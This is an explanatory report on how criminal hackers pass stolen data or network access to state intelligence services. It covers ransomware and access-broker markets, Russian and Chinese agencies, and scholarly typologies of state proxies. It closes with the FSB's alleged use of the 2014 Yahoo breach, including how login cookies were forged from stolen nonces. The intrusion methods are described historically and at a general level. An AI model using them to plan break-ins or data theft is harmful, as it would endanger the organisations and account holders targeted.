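# Handoffs of stolen data and access from criminal hackers to state intelligence services

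## How criminal hacking and state espionage can meet

Criminal hackers break into computers for money and intelligence services do so for information, but they use many of the same methods. Occasionally, a criminal passes stolen data, or access to a hacked system, to a state intelligence service, which is called a handoff. The criminal may be following an order, making a sale or giving in to pressure. Access means any working way into someone else's system, such as a password, a hidden program or a login cookie (the small file that keeps a user signed in to a website).

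Criminal hackers and state intelligence services both have good reason to keep handoffs secret, so the public record is incomplete. These handoffs matter to anyone who holds files a foreign government would want, which now includes the companies that build the most capable AI models.

### How the criminals make their money

An extortion crew breaks into an organisation's network, copies its files, usually scrambles the originals with software called ransomware so that nobody can open them, and demands payment. Much of the pressure to pay now comes from the threat to publish the copies. According to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, companies cope better with losing data than with seeing it published. In many crews, a core group writes the ransomware and runs a leak site, where it posts the files of victims who refuse to pay, while freelance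 affiliates break into the networks. Qilin, a dominant ransomware operation in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85 percent of each ransom.

Most ransomware attacks earn no ransom. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $820 million in ransoms for 2025 and found that 28 percent of victims paid, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The median payment was nearly $60,000.

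Other criminals make money without speaking to a victim, by renting out or selling a botnet, which is a large number of infected computers that one operator controls through his own servers. Ilya Angelov, a Russian whom a US court sentenced to two years in prison in March 2026, helped run a botnet between 2017 and 2021. His group sent spam with infected attachments and sold access to the computers it infected, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian cybercriminal sentenced to prison for using a “botnet” to steal millions*. One ransomware group paid more than a million dollars for that access.

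Access brokers sell a similar product but tend to work one network at a time. Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, found ways into corporate networks and sold them to extortion crews, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He charged up to $1,000 per network plus a percentage of the profits, ITPro reported in *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*.

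The usual price of access is hard to establish. The Record's article also reports that the average price recorded by the security firm Darkweb IQ fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The security company Rapid7 found an average asking price of $113,275 on five criminal forums. Neither figure is a going rate, and the two probably cover different goods. Darkweb IQ describes a market flooded with cheap access of limited use. Rapid7 counted what sellers asked for access to victims whose alleged revenue averaged more than $3 billion, and a few very high asking prices would be enough to raise such an average.

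### Why a spy might want the leftovers

Extortion groups value a stolen file by what its owner will pay to keep it private. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) examines the "case instructions" of Conti, a ransomware group that has since broken up. Conti told its members to look for confidential documents, scans, personnel records, company projects and anything that European privacy law protects, because these gave it leverage in negotiations. Finding such material takes work, and DragonForce, another ransomware group, now offers to analyse affiliates' stolen data for a fee that can exceed 20 percent of the ransom.

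An intelligence service can value a stolen file for its contents even when criminals cannot make money from it. A ministry may refuse to pay a ransom for a diplomat's stolen emails, and a fraudster cannot use a draft negotiating position to empty a bank account. But a rival government can learn from that draft what the other side is ready to concede. Similarly, the design file for a radar component is of little use to a criminal group once the manufacturer has refused to pay, but it could save a foreign arms maker years of work.

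Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that once a criminal crew posts stolen files on its leak site, a foreign intelligence service can download them for free. A crew that wants to sell files to a state therefore has to do so before publishing them. A state can also have a crew's stolen files without ever having dealt with the crew.

### The Russian and Chinese services

Three Russian agencies come up repeatedly: the FSB, the domestic security service and main successor to the Soviet KGB; the SVR, the foreign intelligence service; and the GRU, the military intelligence service. A 2022 study of Russia's cyber agencies by CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that they do not strictly divide their online work along these lines: the FSB attacks targets abroad, and agencies with a foreign brief have targeted Russian journalists and opposition figures.

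The most relevant part of the FSB here is Center 18, formally the Center for Information Security, which is responsible for prosecuting criminal hackers. According to CEPA, it used that power to recruit them, offering a choice between joining the FSB and going to prison. Center 18 was also the FSB's point of contact for Western services sharing intelligence on Russian cybercriminals, and CEPA writes that it used their tips to track down hackers and try to recruit them. The Moscow Times (2021) had reported the same story as a rumour, and CEPA cautions that reliable data on these agencies are limited, so the claim about the tips is best treated as plausible but unproven.

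After the Russian interference in the 2016 US election came to light, the authorities purged Center 18, arresting two of its senior officers for treason and forcing out its head. But the center continued to spy. In the UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023), British officials judged that Star Blizzard, a hacking group that had targeted members of parliament since at least 2015, was almost certainly subordinate to Center 18.

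In the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of staff at the company i-Soon, prosecutors allege that China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security used a large network of private hacking contractors to hide their own involvement. i-Soon alone allegedly worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. A Chinese embassy spokesman suggested that the allegations were a "smear" (Fortune, 2025).

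### Four ways to connect

In an invented example, a criminal crew breaks into a mid-sized maker of hydraulic parts, copies all its files and demands $300,000. The firm refuses to pay. A member of the crew searches the stolen files for anything embarrassing and finds drawings of a missile launcher, because the firm turns out to supply the defence ministry. Those drawings might then reach a foreign intelligence service in several ways.

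An intelligence service may have asked for the stolen data that criminal hackers give it. Tasking is an instruction from a state officer that names a target or the information wanted. The officer might have directed the hackers to a firm from the start, or might have heard about the break-in afterwards and told them what to look for. In the Yahoo breach, two FSB officers paid a young Canadian hacker (Maurer, 2018, *Why the Russian Government Turns a Blind Eye to Cybercriminals*).

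Alternatively, the crew may look for a buyer. A sale could pay well. US prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged the two Chinese ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, while Volkov asked at most $1,000, plus his percentage, for access to a whole company. The prices are only loosely comparable, because i-Soon charged for successfully breaking into a particular inbox, while Volkov's buyers still had to do most of the work themselves.

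A criminal can sell to a state without knowing it, for example when a broker sells a password to an anonymous account on a forum. Europol describes states in the criminal marketplace as "customers among other customers". Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that buying passwords or malicious software there can cost a state less than making its own tools, and attracts less notice.

Intelligence officers can pressure a hacker whom the state could arrest. An officer who already has a file on a hacker with stolen data doesn't need to offer him money. The FSB's Center 18 used this method bluntly when it made hackers choose between working for the FSB and going to prison. Outsiders can find it almost impossible to tell pressure from willing cooperation, because a hacker may send the same data to the same officer out of fear or patriotism.

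In a takeover, a state service uses a criminal's infected machines or servers without any sign that he agreed. This is not strictly a handoff, but the result for the victim is similar. Google's analysts found an example in September 2022. Andromeda, a common piece of criminal malware in the early 2010s, spread through infected USB sticks. Infected computers contacted certain web addresses for instructions, and over the years the registrations of some of those addresses expired. Turla, a hacking group that Google links to the FSB, registered them again. Computers that still carried the old infection then contacted Turla, which worked out whose they were and installed its own spying tools on a selected few in Ukraine.

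It is a technical fact that someone registered the expired addresses in that case. The evidence is weaker that Turla registered them and that Turla belongs to the FSB. Both are judgments by Google's analysts, although the British government also lists Turla under the FSB.

### Tolerance and state robbery

Much of the writing about Russian cybercrime is about the authorities tolerating hackers as long as they rob foreigners. Some evidence of this tolerance is in the malware itself. Version 5.0 of LockBit, a well-known ransomware program, checks a computer's location to avoid infecting Russian-language systems. This is consistent with criminals wanting to avoid trouble with the Russian police, but it is not evidence that they give the police anything.

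Protection goes a step further, with an official shielding a criminal from arrest or warning him of investigations in return for money, favours or work. When the official takes money, the arrangement may be plain corruption, which can enrich him without giving his service any stolen data. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) concerns a Russian security officer who went to prison for taking bribes from cybercriminals. When the criminal provides work instead, he hands over data or access in exchange for protection, and the case belongs under tasking or pressure.

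The security firm Recorded Future believes the Russian state has gone from tolerating its cybercriminals to managing them, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Government Now Actively Managing Cybercrime Groups*. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), a broader assessment of organised crime, says some states offer criminals a safe haven in exchange for services, and that criminal networks can steal data on a state's behalf. But Europol hedges the passage on data theft with "can" and "might" and names no case in it. The passage is a considered judgment by people who see police intelligence, and outsiders cannot check it.

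State agencies also steal money themselves. In February 2025 hackers took $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI quickly blamed North Korea (Fortune, 2025). The thieves were the government's own hackers, so no independent criminal passed anything to a government. State hackers can also moonlight. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes APT41, most likely a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security, as having long committed financial crime on the side, mostly against the video game industry. These cases show that spies and thieves can be the same people, but they are poor evidence about whether an ordinary extortion crew would sell to a spy.

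### Contractors, resellers and end users

This matters for AI because an AI company's most valuable asset is a set of files containing model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Developers usually keep the weights of their best models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission or supervision.

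A criminal could play one of three parts in such a theft. A contractor steals what a state has ordered. A reseller steals on his own initiative and then looks for a buyer, in this case a state. An end user keeps the model and runs or adapts it, perhaps to write better scam messages or to find weaknesses in software.

The same company can be both contractor and reseller. According to the indictment, i-Soon hacked some targets at a ministry's request, and hacked others on its own initiative before offering the results to different bureaus. In one case, its staff broke into the email of a large American religious organisation and tried to sell access to the inboxes. At least one state body responded to the offer with further interest and further direction.

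### What to ask of each case

Four questions help to tell similar cases apart: who made the first approach, what the criminal handed over, what the criminal got in return, and how outsiders know about the handoff.

Who is at risk depends partly on whether the state or the hacker makes the first approach. Governments choose the targets of contractors, while resellers break into whatever systems are poorly secured. The arrangement can change partway through, as it did in the religious organisation's case.

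Much of the trade between criminals and states is in tools, and it is easily mistaken for a handoff of stolen data or access. Google's analysts have observed the GRU-linked group Sandworm using malware available in criminal communities against targets in Ukraine and Poland. Buying such a tool is business with criminals, but it is not a handoff because the purchase does not transfer any victim's data or access.

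A state that rewards hackers with protection from arrest usually leaves less evidence than one that pays them. Payments can leave traces such as a bank transfer, a cryptocurrency record or an invoice, but the main sign of protection is the lack of an arrest, which can have many other explanations.

How far to believe a reported handoff often depends on the evidence for it. That evidence may be a criminal charge, a gang's leaked chats, a seized server, or telemetry, the records that security companies collect from the computers they protect. Sometimes outsiders have only a government's word. Each of these can reveal some kinds of handoff but not others. For example, if a gang stole missile drawings from a hydraulics firm, sold them to an intelligence service in a private chat, and then posted the firm's other files, its leak site would look the same as after any failed extortion.

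## Theories of why states use criminal hackers

Because the evidence is so patchy, analysts' interpretations depend heavily on what they expect to find. If the Russian police arrest a hacker and quietly release him, an analyst who believes that the security services run the country's hackers will see a recruitment, while one who believes that officials mostly ignore them will suspect a bribe or a weak case. Several scholars and one security company have explained their views in enough detail to check them against real cases.

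Most theories of why states use criminal hackers are about "proxies", a broader group that also includes defence companies with government contracts and patriotic volunteers who knock foreign websites offline.

### What a state gains

The obvious reason for states to use criminal hackers is their skill. According to *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of the best-known book on the subject, many private hackers had years of practice before governments set up their own units, and some of those units have struggled to recruit. *Dark Covenant* (Recorded Future, 2021) reports that Sergei Mikhailov, the deputy head of the FSB's Center 18, admitted in the early 2010s that the service did not have enough technical experts.

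A state can also deny ties to a criminal hacker. Sherman (2022), in *Untangling the Russian Web*, points out that Russia's denials are sometimes true, because officials leave many hackers unsupervised. These true denials make the false ones harder to dismiss. Even a denial that few people believe can leave a foreign government arguing about how to respond.

Criminals are also available at short notice. According to Galeotti's *Gangsters at War* (2024), European countries expelled about 400 suspected Russian intelligence officers in the first six months after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian services looked for substitutes, including petty criminals. Mannan adds a defensive motive, which is that hackers with ties to a government are less likely to attack it.

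These motives would apply equally to a state that wanted a website knocked offline. A hacker with stolen files is also attractive because he has already carried out the theft.

### Maurer's three leashes

The political scientist Tim Maurer, in *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), classifies proxies by how tightly a state controls them. He defines a proxy as any intermediary who carries out or directly contributes to an offensive hack that a beneficiary knowingly enables, either by helping or by not intervening.

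Under delegation, the state gives the proxy a job and controls him closely. Maurer's example is the United States, where contractors' staff need top-secret clearance, are not allowed to work remotely and sometimes share a building with the officials they serve. In 2016 US Cyber Command awarded six companies a $460 million contract that included help with offensive operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018).

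Under orchestration, the state gives money, equipment or ideological encouragement to a group that already largely shares its goals. The state therefore relies less on supervision than it does under delegation. Maurer's examples are Iran and Syria.

Sanctioning here means approving, not punishing. The state knows what the hackers are doing and lets them continue. Lawfare's review of Maurer's book stresses that this inaction enables them. Maurer's main example is the former Soviet Union. He treats the three types as ranges on a continuum along which a state can move over time.

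The scheme describes how closely a state controls hackers, not whether it receives the data they steal. A government that ignores a ransomware gang counts as sanctioning it, even if no official ever sees a stolen file. A thief who breaks into a company on his own account and later finds a foreign buyer hardly fits the scheme, because the buyer did nothing to make the theft possible. Yet Maurer cites the view that the history of cyber conflict began in earnest with such a case in 1986, when German hackers searched American computers and sold what they found to the KGB.

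### Healey's ten grades

Jason Healey, an American researcher on cyber conflict, published a finer scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks in 2011. He wanted governments to spend less effort tracing an attack to a particular machine and more asking which state was responsible.

| Healey's grade | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but cannot |
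| State-ignored | Knows about it and takes no action |
| State-encouraged | Urges private attackers on as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support |
| State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details |
| State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act for it |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own staff, who attack without permission |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces |
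| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private hackers together |

The rogue grade is useful for Russia, where an officer may be running hackers for his own profit. But Healey grades attacks, and a handoff can come after the attack is over. If the police knowingly ignored the crew that robbed the hydraulics firm, the attack remains state-ignored even if the missile drawings reach an intelligence service a month later.

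### Egloff's privateers

In *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022), the Swiss political scientist Florian Egloff compares today's hackers and technology companies with the seafarers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. Privateers and the great trading companies fell between state navies and independent pirates. Privateers held government licences that let them rob enemy ships and keep a share of the proceeds. Egloff calls both groups semi-state actors because they worked closely with a government but kept their own aims and sometimes competed with it.

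Privateers who lost their licences when a war ended could turn to piracy, so a government that had encouraged them might later have to hunt them down. A ransomware gang that does favours for an intelligence service could likewise become a nuisance to it.

The analogy with privateering is weaker when it comes to written records. Privateers carried written licences, and courts ruled on whether they could keep what they had taken, whereas a hacker's permission is usually unwritten and an official can withdraw it without telling anyone. This informality suits the official, but it leaves historians without the kind of records that make privateering fairly easy to study.

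### Recorded Future's "Dark Covenant"

Recorded Future's scheme covers only Russia. The 2021 edition distinguishes three kinds of link between the state and criminals:

- **Direct associations** are precise links between state institutions and criminals. The example is Dmitry Dokuchaev, a hacker who became an FSB major, reportedly after the service threatened to prosecute him.
- **Indirect affiliations** are cases in which nobody can establish a direct link, but there are clear signs that the state is using criminals' resources or people.
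- **Tacit agreement** covers crime that happens to serve Russian interests, in its targets or timing, and that the Kremlin allows without any known link.

A gang's place on this scale depends partly on how close it is to the state and partly on how much evidence of the relationship is public. A gang that secretly takes orders from the FSB counts as an indirect affiliation until somebody leaks the messages, and then it becomes a direct association, although the relationship is the same. The lowest grade is also very easy to meet, because a Russian gang that robs American companies serves Russian interests almost by definition, and Recorded Future treats the lack of serious punishment as a sign of tolerance or approval.

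Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (2023) kept the three grades and applied them to the war in Ukraine, when some gangs declared loyalty to the Kremlin and others split. Overlapping targets are even weaker evidence of coordination in wartime, because a patriotic criminal and a military intelligence officer would choose many of the same targets without any contact.

Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that the Russian authorities moved from tolerating criminals to "active management" of them in 2023, and now protect them according to their usefulness. It compares how Russia treated two groups that Western police had targeted. In October 2024, about a week after Western authorities moved against the money-laundering services Cryptex and UAPS, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests in connection with them. Senior members of the ransomware group Conti, some of whom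 apparently had contacts in the intelligence services, faced no comparable crackdown. Recorded Future's explanation is that the launderers brought in money but no intelligence, so the state could do without them.

This prediction can be tested, because useful gangs might fare no better than useless ones. So far only a handful of cases support it, and Recorded Future concedes that the difference might instead depend on which agency investigated. The Investigative Committee, which is separate from the FSB, led the case against the launderers.

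### The principal-agent problem

All these relationships have what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to do a job, but the agent has his own interests and knows things the principal doesn't, such as how skilled he is and what he does when nobody is watching. Mannan lists the usual remedies as screening agents before hiring them, monitoring them at work, and using several at once so that they compete.

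Criminals make especially difficult agents. They may be untrained in keeping secrets and may use crude tools that alert the victim. They often hack for their own profit as well, and a gang with known government ties can cause a diplomatic row by hacking a hospital. Members of a group also fall out with one another. Sherman cites the leaked files of Conti, which showed its members divided over the war in Ukraine.

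A thief who sells stolen data can keep a copy, so an intelligence service that buys a file cannot be sure that it is the only customer or that a second sale won't alert the victim. A buyer also doesn't know what a file is worth until he has read it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. Samples and repeat business partly solve it, which gives both sides a reason to prefer a lasting relationship to a single sale.

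The standard ways of controlling criminal hackers also reduce the benefits of using them. Screening takes time, which matters to a service that wants results quickly. Monitoring leaves messages, payments and witnesses, so the more closely a state controls a hacker, the harder the relationship is to deny. Putting several hackers on one job means more people know about it.

### When hiring is cheaper: a worked example

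Hiring a criminal can cost a state less than using its own officers, as an invented example shows. An intelligence service wants to read the email of 20 foreign officials. Its own officer costs $150 a day and needs four days per inbox, so the job would cost $12,000 in-house. A freelance criminal charges $100 for each inbox he opens, or $2,000 in total. The $100 fee is realistic. Sherman writes that one hacker in the Yahoo case admitted receiving about that much for each successful hack.

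Exposure would cost the service $200,000 in abandoned methods, new servers and diplomatic trouble. The service estimates the risk of exposure at 2 percent if it uses its own staff and 5 percent if it uses the freelancer.

| | Price of the work | Expected cost of exposure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-house | $12,000 | 2% × $200,000 = $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Freelancer | $2,000 | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | $12,000 |

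Hiring wins, and it keeps winning until the freelancer's risk reaches 7 percent. If the government can disown him, so that his exposure costs it only $100,000, the break-even point doubles to 14 percent. In general, hiring is cheaper when:

*fee + (hired risk × cost of exposure if hired) < in-house cost + (in-house risk × cost of exposure in-house)*

Now suppose the emails concern a secret so sensitive that exposure would cost $5 million. The in-house total rises to $112,000, while the freelancer's total is $252,000, or $127,000 if deniability again halves the damage. The service should do this job itself, since that is cheaper in either case. The argument therefore predicts that states will give outsiders routine targets whose exposure would cost little and keep the most sensitive ones for themselves.

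The result depends heavily on the fee. At the lowest price i-Soon allegedly charged Chinese ministries, $10,000 per inbox, the same 20 accounts would cost $200,000. A ministry that pays that much probably can't do the work itself, or has an official who profits from the contract.

A hacker who resells stolen data or access has already done the work of breaking in, so he may accept any price that beats his next-best offer. Buying from him also spares the intelligence service the risk of being caught during the break-in, although he could still tell others about the deal.

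### When a state is legally responsible

A state that controls criminal hackers can be legally responsible for what they do, as well as publicly blamed for it. States are legally responsible for the conduct of their own officers. For private people, the usual test is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 8, a person's conduct counts as the state's if he acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

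Courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, armed and trained them, but the court held that it would answer for their abuses only if it had **effective control** of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, **overall control**. Under this test a state answers for an armed group if it supports the group and helps to plan its general activity, even without ordering each act. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt the looser test in 2007 and kept its own. (Lawfare's reviewer uses "effective control" to describe Maurer's delegation, but he is not applying the court's test.)

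The looser test would make only a limited difference in cases involving hackers, because the Yugoslavia tribunal meant it for organised, hierarchical groups and still required specific instructions for a lone individual. A freelance hacker is a lone individual, and a ransomware gang whose affiliates come and go doesn't much resemble an organised, hierarchical group.

Tasking most clearly meets Article 8, because the hacker is acting on instructions. Pressure also meets it if it ends in an order to steal something. Mere tolerance fails under either test. So does an ordinary purchase of stolen files, because the theft was over before the state became involved. A state can take on responsibility afterwards by acknowledging and adopting the act as its own, but a state that bought the files secretly has good reason not to. An officer who uses his position to protect a hacker by warning him about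 an investigation implicates the state in the warning, but not automatically in the hacker's thefts. In a takeover, the state's own officers do the hacking, so the difficulty is proving who they are.

A legal case against a state requires both a proven link to the act and a breach of an international obligation, and many lawyers think that peacetime spying does not in itself breach one. This limits a promise made in a 2013 report by UN experts. As Maurer recounts, 15 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts". A follow-up report in 2015 added that states should try to stop others from using their territory for such acts, which comes closer to covering states that only tolerate hackers.

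A prosecutor can charge an intelligence officer with conspiracy without showing that the officer's government is responsible under Article 8.

### Who is in charge in Russia?

The late Anton Nosik, a pioneer of the Russian internet, made one of the strongest claims of central control. Galeotti quotes him as saying in 2006 that every Russian hacker outside prison had a handler in the FSB or the Interior Ministry, and that an FSB general gave the orders.

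Sherman and Galeotti both reject this picture. Sherman describes a web of front companies, recruited criminals, patriotic volunteers and hackers who pitch their services to the state. Some of the ties are through family, and others are corrupt, as when a local FSB officer sells hackers protection, known in Russian slang as a *krysha*, or "roof". President Putin sets the general direction, and ambitious people below him compete to guess what would please him. Sherman doubts that senior Kremlin officials know much about individual recruitments.

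Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian crime, finds some coordination in the Presidential Administration but little strategic direction on the use of criminals. The leadership asks for results and leaves the methods to the agencies, each of which has developed its own. He argues that the FSB was the first to use criminals, partly because its own corruption gave it so many contacts among them.

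He also thinks the relationship has changed. From about 2012 Russia was a "conscription state", in which officials could demand an occasional service from any person, company or gang. Since the 2022 invasion it has become a "mobilization state" that expects everyone to contribute to the war. A criminal's exposure to such demands depends on what he has left in Russia, such as family, property or a business that needs access to the country.

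Galeotti relies heavily on interviews with unnamed officials, and Sherman describes the public evidence on what the state pays as anecdotal. Their account is also hard to refute, because a web that includes ordered hacks, freelance hacks and corrupt favours can accommodate almost any new case.

Recorded Future's view is closer to Sherman and Galeotti's than its phrase "active management" suggests, since it also describes a bargain with no single chain of command. To explain why some criminals are protected, Recorded Future emphasises their usefulness to the state, while Sherman and Galeotti give more weight to which officers they know or pay. The launderers' case mildly favours Recorded Future. US authorities say that the launderers' services handled more than a billion dollars, so they could presumably have afforded a large bribe, yet the police still acted against them. However, they may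 have been paying the wrong agency.

### What each theory predicts

Healey's scale describes cases but predicts little by itself, while the other accounts imply predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Account | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation (Maurer) | Orders that name targets, regular pay, checks on the hacker's work | Hackers choose the targets and officials learn of them later |
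| Orchestration (Maurer) | State support for hackers who share its aims | Hackers who would work for any paying government |
| Sanctioning (Maurer) | Impunity for robbing foreigners, with no orders or deliveries | Regular deliveries of stolen data to officers |
| Semi-state actors (Egloff) | The same hackers serve the state and rob for themselves, with friction between the two | Hackers who give up private crime once the state hires them |
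| Managed market (Recorded Future) | Gangs that supply intelligence stay free while others go to prison | Equally useful gangs fare very differently |
| Principal-agent argument | Payment by result, and routine targets for outsiders | Criminals routinely handle the most sensitive operations |
| Central control (Nosik) | Orders that lead back to one authority, and similar treatment everywhere | Rival agencies recruit or arrest each other's hackers |
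| Loose web (Sherman, Galeotti) | Local deals, bribes, and hackers who approach officials first | One office assigns work to many unconnected gangs |

The fact that a hacker has stayed out of prison is consistent with nearly every theory in the table. A dated request for a particular person's emails is much more useful for distinguishing between the theories, especially if it also shows who wrote first and what that person offered.

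## Court records: the FSB and the 2014 Yahoo breach

In March 2017 American prosecutors announced charges against two FSB officers and two criminal hackers over a break-in at Yahoo, the Californian webmail company. It was the first US criminal case to name serving FSB officers as defendants for hacking, according to the Associated Press's *'Hacker-for-hire' pleads guilty to Yahoo breach* (2017). The prosecutors also published a series of dated requests for particular people's emails.

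The fullest account is the US Department of Justice's 47-count indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*. An indictment is an accusation approved by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence without the defence and decide only whether it is enough to justify a trial. Only one of the four men charged has appeared in a US court, so most of the indictment's claims are still allegations.

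Journalists often confuse Yahoo's two huge breaches. The first, in August 2013, affected all three billion of its accounts. The charges concern the second, which began in early 2014 and exposed more than 500 million. The Register's *Canadian! fella! admits! hacking! Gmail! inboxes! amid! Yahoo! megahack!* (2017) applied the three billion figure to the FSB case, and Eckel (2025), in *The Hidden Threat*, wrote of "billions" of stolen accounts.

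### A fugitive whom Center 18 did not arrest

Alexsey Belan, a Latvian-born Russian hacker, was already a fugitive. US grand juries had charged him in 2012 and 2013 with breaking into three American e-commerce companies. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013 at the US's request, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. Russia received an Interpol notice asking for his arrest that July, and in November the FBI put him on its list of most wanted cyber criminals, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*.

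Center 18 was the FBI's contact point in Moscow, so it was the natural place to ask for help with Belan. "Rather than arrest him, however, the FSB officers used him," the prosecutors wrote. They named Dmitry Dokuchaev, a 33-year-old officer in the center's second division, and his superior, Igor Sushchin, 43. Sushchin was also head of information security at a Russian investment bank. The grand jury did not know whether the bank was aware that he worked for the FSB.

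A third man appears only as "FSB Officer 3", described as the senior FSB official assigned to Center 18. RFE/RL's *Former FSB Employee Jailed For Six Years In High-Profile Treason Case* identifies him as Colonel Sergei Mikhailov, Dokuchaev's boss. The identification is plausible, but Mikhailov was the center's deputy head, and the description would fit the head at least as well.

Prosecutors do not explain how Belan met the officers or who first suggested Yahoo. They allege that the conspiracy began by January 2014 and that the officers used Belan to get into the company's network, which would make him a contractor. Someone in the group had been exploring the network since early 2014, but the first dated act by either officer came in October, when Dokuchaev looked up accounts inside Yahoo. The published dates are therefore also consistent with Belan breaking in for his own purposes and bringing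 the officers in later.

### What the officers received

Belan allegedly gave the officers a way into Yahoo that they could use by themselves. It had three parts.

The first was a copy of at least part of Yahoo's user database, which Belan took in November and December 2014. It held users' names, phone numbers, answers to security questions and recovery email addresses, which people give in case they lose their passwords. It also held some of the secret values that Yahoo used to recognise its users, but no emails.

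The second was Yahoo's account management tool, which staff used to view and change individual accounts. The tool could not search the text of the whole database, but the officers could search the stolen copy. If they were interested in a company, they could search the copy for users whose recovery email address was at that company, then look up each one in the tool. Those users probably worked there. In February 2016 Dokuchaev opened the private Yahoo accounts of three officers of an American cloud storage company.

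The third was the means to forge login cookies, which opened mailboxes without a password. The group forged some cookies with programs it had placed on Yahoo's network and others on outside computers. It used the cookies to read the contents of more than 6,500 accounts.

The officers learned to do this themselves. On July 20, 2015, Dokuchaev sent Sushchin a forged cookie for one account, with instructions and a screenshot of the program Sushchin needed. Officers who can open mailboxes themselves do not have to reveal their targets to a criminal, although Belan continued to forge cookies for some of the state's targets.

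### The evidence in the password dates

The strongest technical evidence in the indictment comes from the dates on which Yahoo's users changed their passwords.

Yahoo gave each account a secret value called a nonce. Anyone forging a cookie outside Yahoo's network needed the account's nonce, and the stolen database contained these nonces. When a user changed their password, Yahoo's system also replaced the nonce, so the stolen one stopped working.

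Suppose Anna last changed her password in October 2014 and Boris changed his that December. A copy of the database from early November would contain Anna's current nonce but an outdated one for Boris, so cookies forged from that copy would open Anna's mailbox but not Boris's.

Prosecutors report this pattern. The forgers got into accounts whose users had not changed their passwords since the theft, including some who had changed them just before it, but failed with users who had changed them afterwards. If the forgers had used a newer copy or some other method, there would have been no reason for the cutoff to fall at the date of the theft.

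This ties the forged cookies to one stolen copy, but it does not identify the forgers. To identify them, prosecutors rely on other evidence, much of which they describe without showing. They allege that part of the database went to a computer under Belan's control, and they give the dates and contents of messages between the officers. They don't explain how they obtained the messages. One likely source is the group's email, because the conspirators used American providers, which US courts can order to hand over records.

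Yahoo's records may also be incomplete, because Belan allegedly installed a program there to remove traces of the break-in. The figure of 6,500 opened accounts could therefore be too low.

### Spying and stealing through the same break-in

Many of the victims were obvious targets for an intelligence service, including Russian journalists and politicians who criticised the government, diplomats, and American officials who worked on cyber security, in the military or at the White House. The group also read the mail of people at other internet companies, whose messages might help it get into more accounts.

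The clearest example concerns a former economics minister of a country bordering Russia and his wife. On December 18, 2015, FSB Officer 3, a senior officer, sent Sushchin information about a company the couple controlled. Three days later, Dokuchaev sent Sushchin a forged cookie for the wife's account, and Sushchin replied the same day with a report on the couple. In May 2016, as a result of Officer 3's interest in the couple, Belan, a wanted criminal, forged another cookie that could be used to enter the wife's mailbox.

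Belan also exploited Yahoo's users for money. Prosecutors say that on November 10, 2014, the day he allegedly took the first part of the database, he altered Yahoo's search engine so that people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs could end up at an online pharmacy. He earned commission on the traffic. He searched mailboxes for credit card numbers and gift cards. For several months in 2015 he forged cookies in bulk, at least 17,000 of them on or about July 16 alone. This gave spammers access to the victims' contact lists, which were useful because spam works better when it appears to come from a friend.

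| Accounts affected | What the group did | For whom, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 million | Copied account details | The officers and Belan |
| More than 30 million | Forged cookies in order to steal contact lists | Belan |
| More than 6,500 | Read the contents using forged cookies | The officers and Belan, in unknown shares |
| At least 80 | Ordered passwords for accounts at other providers | The officers |
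| At least 15 | Searched for gift cards in October 2016 | Belan |

Belan's spam scheme therefore involved about 4,600 times as many accounts as the group read one by one. It also put the spying at risk, because tampering with search results and forging thousands of cookies gave Yahoo more chances to notice the intruders. Belan fits Egloff's idea of a semi-state actor well, since he served the government while running his own business. Prosecutors do not report that the officers complained about the scheme.

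Some of the other targets are harder to explain. The group opened accounts belonging to 14 employees of a Swiss bitcoin and banking firm, a senior officer of an American airline, a Shanghai-based manager at a private equity firm and a gambling official in Nevada. emptywheel's *The Yahoo Indictment*, a post on an American national security blog, raises the possibility that Belan chose these targets for himself. Prosecutors allege that he opened the accounts at the bitcoin firm and the airline, but they attribute the Nevada break-in to Dokuchaev, so Belan's private business cannot explain the whole list.

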